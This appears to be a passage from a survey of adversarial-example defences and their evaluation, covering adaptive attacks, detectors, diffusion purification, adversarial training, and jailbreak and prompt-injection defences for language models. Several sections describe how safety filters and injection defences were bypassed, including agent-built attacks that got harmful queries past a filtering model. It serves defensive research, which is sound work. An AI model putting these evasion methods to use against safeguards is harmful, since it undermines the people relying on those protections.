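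Athalye and colleagues list other signs that a test may be faulty, though a faulty test may show none of them. A one-step attack may beat a multi-step one, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. The success rate may not rise with a larger perturbation budget, or may stay below 100% with an unlimited one, which would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

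### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them, starting with the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tried to end this cycle with guidelines that asked designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defences, using several kinds of attack. Running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because people tuned those settings against older defences. Designers should also work out why existing attacks fail, and build new ones that don't fail for the same reason.

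According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Most added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail.

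The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common fault in the original tests was a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose an attacker must fool both a classifier and a detector, and maximises the sum of two scores, each of which is positive when the image fools that part. An image with scores of 10 and −2 has a higher sum than one with scores of 1 and 1, so even a perfect optimiser would pick it, although only the second image fools both parts. Tramèr and colleagues call such losses inconsistent. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

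### Twelve defences for language models

Language model researchers mostly went back to static tests. Nasr and colleagues found that the tests usually replayed a fixed set of known jailbreaks or prompt injections, or ran a generic attack with little computing power, and they considered this worse than the state of research on adversarial examples a decade earlier.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve recent defences of four kinds: special prompts, training on known attacks, filters, and methods that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Each defence faced the attack that seemed most likely to work against it. Some attacks used gradients or reinforcement learning, and others had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. The study also included an online competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time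 against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used the original papers' benchmarks, which differed.

Adaptive attacks don't always achieve this much. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, tried hand-designed adaptive attacks on three recent models. Switching from a standard attack template to these attacks raised the success rate from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5-mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks now lag behind defences. That may be true of simple attacks, but an automated search or a large competition might still find a better attack than these hand-written ones.

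### AI agents that write attacks

If AI agents could design adaptive attacks, every defence could be tested against one with little effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do this for image classifiers. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defended classifier. The defence counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 defences from published research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

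The agent works in four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in this first version, made progress as follows:

| Step | Research defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a multi-step attack | 11 |

The 11 successes are 21% or 22% of the total, depending on rounding. When a defence's obfuscated gradients misdirected the final attack, the agent never found a fix, although the remedies had been public since 2018. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

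The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences. Several agents together broke 37% of these and 87% of the simplified ones. AI models have since become much better at programming, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

Agents can also develop general attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Code started with more than 30 existing white-box attacks on language models, then repeatedly proposed and tested new algorithms, using each result to improve the next. The best algorithm got up to 80% of harmful queries past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that filters messages, compared with 48% for the best existing attack. Another algorithm succeeded in every attempt against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared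 with 82% for the best existing attack after automated tuning. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning parts of older attacks.

These results weaken but don't fully overturn the conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues regard a good choice of loss as the key to an adaptive attack, but in *Claudini* people chose the loss and agents improved the method of optimising it. The agents also didn't tailor the algorithm used on Meta-SecAlign to that defence, because they developed it using other models and an unrelated task. AutoAdvExBench leaves the whole attack to the agent, and in 2025 agents still failed on most of the research defences. *Claudini* argues that automated searches like its own should now be the minimum test for any new defence.

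### Adapting without knowing the defence

An attacker who can see whether each attempt works can adapt to a defence without knowing what it is. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, a defence against prompt injection that relies on a prompt hidden from the attacker. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

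An attacker who can't see the defence can sometimes get past it in few attempts. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a language model rewrote prompt injections without seeing the text of the defence. Within 50 queries, it found one that always got past the strongest single defensive prompt for GPT-4.1-mini. A similar attack on Claude Sonnet 5 found none in 900 queries, but a different model did the rewriting, so the difference may not be due to the target alone. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows its black-box attacker up to ten rounds of queries against each defence. Some defences explain their decisions, and the attacker may use those explanations to improve the next attempt.

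*AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for prompt injection, found that adaptive attacks regain a substantial success rate against most defences that stop fixed attacks. In a few cases, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. An adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attack, so these cases show that the search for a better attack was imperfect. The same is true when a black-box attack beats a white-box one.

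How much protection a defence gives in practice therefore depends on how many attackers adapt. If a share p of them do, the overall success rate is

p × (success rate of adaptive attacks) + (1 − p) × (success rate of static attacks)

Suppose attacks succeed 95% of the time when the attacker adapts to the defence and 1% of the time otherwise, close to what Nasr and colleagues measured for two prompt-based defences. If 1% of attackers adapt, about 2% of attacks succeed. If half of them adapt, 48% succeed.

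Automation is likely to raise p, because adapting can now take a few dozen queries or a few dollars instead of an expert's time. It can also raise the static rate, since anyone can copy a successful attack once someone shares it. A claim that a defence stops unaware attackers may therefore become false soon after release.

Such a claim stays true for longer if attackers get little feedback. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn whether an agent followed them, and a service can limit queries or close suspicious accounts. But if the defence is available to buy or download, the attacker can practise on their own copy first.

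## Detection and purification: defences that act on the input

Detection and purification don't change the classifier's weights, so a developer can add either to a finished model. Researchers have reported impressive results for both, but most shrank once attackers took the defence into account.

### What a detector measures

A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. Published detectors base the score on several kinds of evidence:

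- **Input statistics.** Principal component analysis describes an image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much natural images vary along them. One detector flags images that make unusual use of the patterns that natural images hardly need.
- **Activations.** These are the values inside the network as it processes an input. A detector can compare them with the activations of training images that have the same label, or pass them to a second network trained to recognise attacks.
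- **Consistency under change.** The detector blurs the image, or switches off random parts of the network, and checks whether the prediction stays the same.
- **Perplexity.** This score for text measures how badly a language model predicts it.

For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the language model gave to token i after reading the earlier ones, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

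If a language model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1/20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. Gradient-based searches such as GCG often produce gibberish, which has a very high perplexity. A jailbreak in fluent prose can have the same perplexity as an innocent question, in which case no perplexity threshold will separate the two.

When a detector's scores for attacks and genuine inputs overlap, a stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine inputs. Carlini and Wagner retrained a detector that reads activations and found that it caught 81% of attacks (the true-positive rate) and rejected 28% of genuine inputs (the false-positive rate). If a service received 100,000 images, 100 of them attacks, this detector would catch 81 attacks and reject about 28,000 genuine images, or some 345 for each attack caught.

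Accuracy alone does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and genuine images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%, and so does one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of genuine images. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend that researchers report at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

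### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector, because the original tests had used weak attacks. The activation detector described above had caught 99% of the weak attacks in its original tests.

Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. In MNIST, the pixels at the edge of a digit's image are almost always zero, and standard attacks change them slightly. The detector based on principal components responded to these changes. It did not distinguish natural from adversarial images on CIFAR-10, where the edges contain part of the picture.

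To attack a detector on purpose, Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier and treated the pair as one network with an extra class, "adversarial". If Z_F(x) are the classifier's logits and Z_D(x) is the detector's score, positive for a suspected attack, the extra class has the logit

(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. A detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so the joint network outputs "adversarial". With a score of −0.5, the extra class has a logit of only 4, and the network outputs the ordinary label. An attacker can run a standard targeted attack on this joint network, which fools the classifier and the detector together.

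The next table shows how much larger the changes in this kind of attack had to be to get past four of the detectors. The sizes are mean L2 distances from the original image.

| Detector | Dataset | Attacks caught if the attacker is unaware | Change needed without the detector | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for attacks | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
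| Second network that reads activations | CIFAR-10 | 81%, at 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The attacker didn't need the detector's parameters either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the extra-class detector on different data, and 98% of the attacks they built on the copy worked on the original.

The detector based on disagreement did best. The joint-network attack failed against it, with 60% of adversarial images still detected. Carlini and Wagner then averaged the attack loss over many random versions of the network, and 98% of their attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, evading the detector required changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see the changes. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

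### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input, not label it correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that if computing time doesn't matter, detection's advantage over classification is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

Call a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image x̂ that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, the classifier works as follows:

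1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ instead. But x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so

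d(x, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to ε, so if it accepts x′, it gives x′ the correct label. The classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Neither construction is practical, because searching every image near an input is infeasible for a deep network.

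Anyone can use the theorem to check a published claim by halving the detector's budget and comparing the classifier it implies with the best known ones. One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error rate of 5%, missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks with an L2 size of at most 4, and falsely rejected up to 20% of genuine images. Even if these errors never overlap, the detector handles at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% of images correctly. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

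Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Some of the implied accuracies would still be records. One detector's results imply at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 10/255, while the top RobustBench entry in April 2026 had 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255.

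A claim that fails this check could still be true, because classifiers with unlimited computing time might be easier to make robust. Tramèr doubts this, since a shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power. His simpler explanation is that most of the detectors had faced only fixed attacks. Defences with mathematical guarantees, where weak testing can't inflate the figures, fit the theorem closely. The best such classifier he cites guaranteed 39% at 4/255, and the best such detector 37% at 8/255.

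The theorem doesn't cover every attack. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Jailbreaks usually have no original input from which to measure a distance.

### Stateful detection

The detectors described so far check each input separately, while a stateful detector compares each input with earlier ones. A query attack on one image sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of it, and these resemble each other much more than unrelated users' images do.

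*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how stateful detectors developed. An early one compared each image with the same user's last 50 queries, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading queries over many accounts. Blacklight prevented this by storing compact fingerprints of queries from all users. Feng et al. then designed an adaptive attack that evaded the existing stateful detectors by varying its step sizes to make successive queries less alike.

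AdvQDet handles a new image in three steps:

1. An encoder, adapted from CLIP, turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. The detector compares this embedding with the stored embeddings of past queries from all users.
3. If any of them is more similar than a threshold allows, the detector flags the query. It can then return the stored answer to the earlier query.

Returning an old answer is subtler than blocking the attacker. An attacker who estimates a slope from two nearby queries gets the same scores for both, so the estimated slope is zero. To make the detector harder to evade, its designers trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to different versions of an image, including versions altered to push their embeddings apart.

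Across five datasets and seven query attacks, AdvQDet detected an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five. Square Attack needed an average of 2,317 queries in the comparison described earlier, so a detector this quick would interrupt it almost at the start. AdvQDet also withstood three types of adaptive attack, but its designers chose those attacks, and its predecessors had looked effective until Feng et al. attacked them. Keeping a longer history of queries makes detection more reliable but takes more storage. Earlier stateful detectors also often flagged honest users when their thresholds were strict enough to catch most attacks.

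The type of attack predicts well whether stateful detection will work. This defence can stop a query attack but does nothing against a transfer attack, because the attacker builds the adversarial image on a surrogate and sends the target only the finished image. A white-box attacker can do the same with a private copy of the model. The label "black-box" is too broad for this prediction, since it covers both query and transfer attacks. If an attacker tries transfer first and queries only when it fails, stateful detection would stop only the queries.

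### DiffPure

Most research on purification since 2022 has used diffusion models. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to a suspect image and has a diffusion model remove it again. It works in three steps:

1. Mix the input x with random noise z, up to a chosen time t between 0 and 1:

   x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z

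2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t to 0. At each small step it removes some of the noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
3. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

The function α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases, so a larger t means more noise. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1. With a standard noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image's pixel values are multiplied by 0.95 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, which turns a budget of 8/255 into 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the attacker's change.

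The noise leaves the attack at 95% of its strength but makes attacked and clean images harder to tell apart. Nie and colleagues proved that the statistical difference between the two never grows as t increases. The diffusion model then fills in the detail hidden by the noise with what is plausible in a natural image.

A larger t adds more noise, which removes more of the attack but also more of the image. In one test, raising t from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. With still more noise, robust accuracy falls too, because the classifier can no longer recognise the purified image. The best t ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the kind of attack, which a defender can't know in advance.

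The randomness also matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that if both the noising and the denoising follow the deterministic version of the diffusion equations, the original input comes back with the attack intact. Nie and colleagues kept the random noising but made the denoising deterministic, and robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Randomness also makes a defence harder to test, so that comparison may overstate how much protection randomness gives.

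### Better gradients, lower robust accuracy

DiffPure's main result on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, with a budget of 8/255. This was about five points higher than the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, DiffPure scored 40.93%.

Attacking DiffPure directly requires backpropagating through dozens or hundreds of denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the details of every step and runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors build up when it is computed.

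In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) got a more useful gradient from a shortened purifier, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and so fits in memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed the exact gradient of the whole process. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) did the same in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saving only the image at each step and recomputing everything else when needed, which roughly doubled the running time.

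The next table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each attack averages its gradients over random runs of the purifier.

| Study | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | PGD | 46.84% |
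| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Exact | PGD | 55.96% |
| Du and colleagues | Identity function as a stand-in (BPDA) | PGD | 86.08% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD | 41.76% |

Every row describes a white-box attacker who knows the defence and has the same budget, yet robust accuracy ranges from 42% to 86%. Calling a test "white-box and adaptive" is therefore too vague. The BPDA result is the most misleading. The identity function approximates JPEG compression or blurring well, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that a diffusion model changes the structure of even a clean image, so the identity function's gradient doesn't match what the purifier does.

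The exact gradient in the 2024 study gave a higher robust accuracy than Lee and Kim's approximate one, so other details of the attacks must matter too. *ADBM* (2024) criticises earlier tests for using too few attack steps or too few random samples. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients through these purifiers. In one, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

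Other purifiers did even worse. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's tests, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. Du and colleagues reduced a purifier built on an energy-based model, an older kind of image generator, from 54.90% to 6.08%. They also reduced DiffPure's ImageNet result from 40.93% to 22%, on a sample of 100 images.

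Only one of DiffPure's results was closely reproduced. For an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% with exact gradients. That budget is much tighter than one that lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255, which allows a change with an L2 size of up to 1.74.

### Scoring a random defence

DiffPure may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a tester needs a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded. Suppose the classifier mislabels an adversarial image after 20% of purification runs. An attacker with one try succeeds 20% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times and needs only one success succeeds 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. If the defender purifies the image many times and takes a majority vote of the resulting labels, the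 attack almost never succeeds.

Early studies purified each final image once. Du and colleagues repeated this test three times on 60 images and measured robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%. When they averaged 50 purifications per image, the results ranged only from 55% to 58%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that a single purification also underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit the same image. Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. With this rule and corrected gradients, they found robust accuracy below 17.19%.

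The right rule depends on the application. A login system can lock an account after a few failures, while a spammer can resend the same message indefinitely. A stateful detector could help defend a random purifier against repeated attempts, because it would recognise a resubmitted image and return the first answer again.

Kassis and colleagues recommend majority voting, which they found partly protects against attacks with a fixed budget. They then defeated it with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, reducing reported robust accuracy to near zero. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a different diffusion purifier, also measured 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under this attack. These figures don't belong in the table above because the attack limits how visible the change is, not how much each pixel changes.

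Test methods still varied in 2026. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 random samples per step, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a purifier without randomness, but its white-box attacks estimate the gradient with BPDA. Given DiffPure's drop from 86% to 42%, this result needs a test with exact gradients, although the drop may be smaller for a different purifier.

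### Purification by compression

The compression-based purifiers that Räber and colleagues tested need much less computation than diffusion models. In their results, the ranking of defences can reverse when the attacker's label changes. All three attackers in these tests have the classifier's gradients. The black-box attacker doesn't know about the compression, and only the white-box attacker has gradients through it.

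The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of PGD. The gray-box attacker uses the gradients of a network trained to imitate the compressor. All the compressors except JPEG are neural networks.

| Compressor | No attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 0.02% | 78.72% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 0.24% | 5.19% |
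| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 4.98% | 9.01% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 26.64% | 23.92% |

Hyperprior is by far the best defence in the white-box column, where it has no downside, but the worst in the other two. Its true gradients are useless to an attacker, and when Räber and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the attack did about equally well. An attacker who ignores those gradients and uses an imitation instead defeats Hyperprior almost completely. By the nesting argument, a white-box attacker could do the same, so Hyperprior's true white-box robustness is at most 0.02%.

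CRDR can reconstruct images at different levels of realism. At high realism, it invents plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes attacks harder. Their results support this, since under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, CRDR kept 19.22% accuracy with high realism but only 7.68% with low realism. The protection is still modest, because at 8/255, extending the attack on the high-realism version from 10 steps to 400 lowered its accuracy from 24.36% to 6.46%. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, and it made all of them less accurate.

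Developers could also purify what an AI agent sees. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on 60 pages from a web shop. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

### Detecting by purifying

Purification and detection overlap, because a purifier can serve as a detector. If F(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities and g is the purifier, the detector flags an input when

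‖F(x) − F(g(x))‖ > τ

where τ is the threshold. A genuine photograph of a dog should remain a dog after light smoothing. If the label changes from "cat" to "dog", the original image probably depended on fine detail that an attacker had added. Feature squeezing, a method by Xu et al., compares predictions in this way after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of colours. MagNet both rejects images and repairs them, and two of the ten "detectors" that Carlini and Wagner tested don't necessarily reject anything. One of them blurs the image before classifying it, and the other keeps only the image's main components.

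Such a system can either reject a flagged image or return the label of its purified version. Returning the label helps honest users whose images were flagged by mistake, but it is only as safe as the purifier. An attacker who knows the system has to make F(x) and F(g(x)) wrong in the same way. If g barely changes the image, as with blurring, an attack on one output will often work on the other. When Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra layer of the network, they needed no larger changes to the image than they did without the blur.

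Tramèr's construction turns a detector into a purifier. When the detector rejects an image, the classifier replaces it with a nearby image that the detector accepts, and labels that one instead. Given unlimited computing time, a detector robust to attacks of a given size would therefore give a purifier robust to attacks of half that size.

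## Robust training and robust inference: defences in the weights and at run time

Robust training changes the classifier's weights, and robust inference changes how it computes an answer, whereas detection and purification do neither. Adversarial training, the main form of robust training, has held up better than most defences. Both defences that kept their claimed accuracy in the 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues were forms of it. Robust inference has a weaker record, apart from one method with a mathematical guarantee.

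### Adversarial training

An attacker who runs PGD looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. Mądry and colleagues put this search inside the defender's own problem, which is to find the weights θ that keep the worst case small:

min_θ E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε in the inner maximisation

Here E is the average over labelled images (x, y). The training loop works on the two problems in turn:

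1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD on each image, using the current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, then take the next batch.

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions if the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs reached many different local maxima with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks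 would not find examples with much higher loss.

The attack in step 2 has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM at large budgets, the networks adapted to that attack's narrow range of examples and had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, since small ones trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image. Even the large CIFAR-10 network classified only 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training.

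*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much compute. A rough count gives a similar figure. If running the network forwards takes 1 unit of compute, backpropagation takes about 2, half of it for the gradients with respect to the weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes 3 units, while an attack step takes only 2 because it doesn't need the weight gradients. Ten attack steps and one ordinary step take 23 units. The paper's loss also includes the unaltered images, which adds about 3 more. The total of 26 units is 8.7 times the compute for an ordinary step.

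### How far scaling can go

Larger networks and more training images both improve robust accuracy. To predict by how much, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the results. With synthetic images of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are fitted constants.

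According to the fit, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computing power, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, while the older network, with 267 million weights, scored 70.69%. With more computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, which was still the best score on RobustBench in April 2026.

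The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with more than 10²¹ for the study's best network. Running 10³⁰ operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs from 2024.

To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the labelled images invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or replaced it with a recognisable picture of something else. Without these images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

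The assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter an image's true class therefore fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images when the attack targets a very robust network. The exact share is uncertain because few people took part and all of them worked on the project.

*RobustBench* also ranks networks on other datasets and budgets. The next table shows the leaders in a version of the rankings whose newest entries date from 2024. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and its images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10.

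| Dataset | Budget | Leader | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Bartoldson et al. | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 size of 0.5 | Wang et al. | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | Wang et al. | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | Xu et al. | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These rankings can't show whether robust training works better than robust inference, because the entry rules exclude many robust inference defences. An entry must have useful gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation when it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues adopted these rules because defences that break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness.

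### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of change, up to a maximum size called the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with other budgets. Accuracy was the same or better when the attack stayed within the training budget. The MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply soon after the attack exceeded it.

Changing the norm also allows perturbations that the network was not trained on. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

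Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy under natural changes to an image. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinarily trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three trained to resist small per-pixel changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average across the standard set of corruptions. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* similarly found that adversarial fine-tuning helped a common image classifier with structural variations but not with changes in colour.

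Language models have the same problem with unfamiliar attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested R2D2, a version of the open-weight model Mistral-7B that its developers had trained against the GCG jailbreak method. In PAIR and TAP-Transfer, a language model writes the jailbreaks in ordinary prose. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. The table gives attack success rates.

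| Attack | Mistral with ordinary safety training | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 68.7% |

R2D2 resists GCG well, but against PAIR it does only slightly better than the ordinary model. The two models had different fine-tuning before the defence, so the table isn't an exact before-and-after comparison.

One response is to vary the attack during training. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, trained some of their networks with budgets drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.09. They tested FGSM only within the same range, so their results don't show how the networks perform outside it.

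### Cheaper variants for large models

Most developers lack the resources to do nine times the computation at every training step of a large model, so they usually start from a finished model and change as little of it as possible.

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves all the model's weights fixed. A model such as CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of several captions. The defender adds a few trainable vectors to the captions and adjusts them until attacked images match the right captions again. Sixteen vectors of 512 numbers each give 8,192 values to train, whereas CLIP has more than 100 million weights. Because the part of the model that processes images hasn't changed, the attack still moves the image's embedding as far as before, and prompt tuning can only change the boundaries between classes.

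Adversarial contrastive tuning retrains the image encoder to keep an attacked image's embedding close to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. This takes more compute than leaving the encoder unchanged, but the training isn't tied to one set of classes, so the robustness can carry over to new tasks.

Finding attacks on language models takes a lot of compute. Text is discrete, so a search such as GCG has to try many word substitutions at each step, and adversarial training would repeat that search for a large number of examples. Activations are continuous, so a defender can instead use gradients to find damaging changes to them directly, then train the model to behave safely despite those changes. But some of these changes may be impossible to produce with a real prompt, and real jailbreaks may move the activations in other directions.

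Vaccine, one of the methods in *Safety at Scale*, applies this idea to harmful fine-tuning. It disturbs the model's embeddings during safety training, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to undo that training. A version that uses fewer resources disturbs only the layers that matter most for safety.

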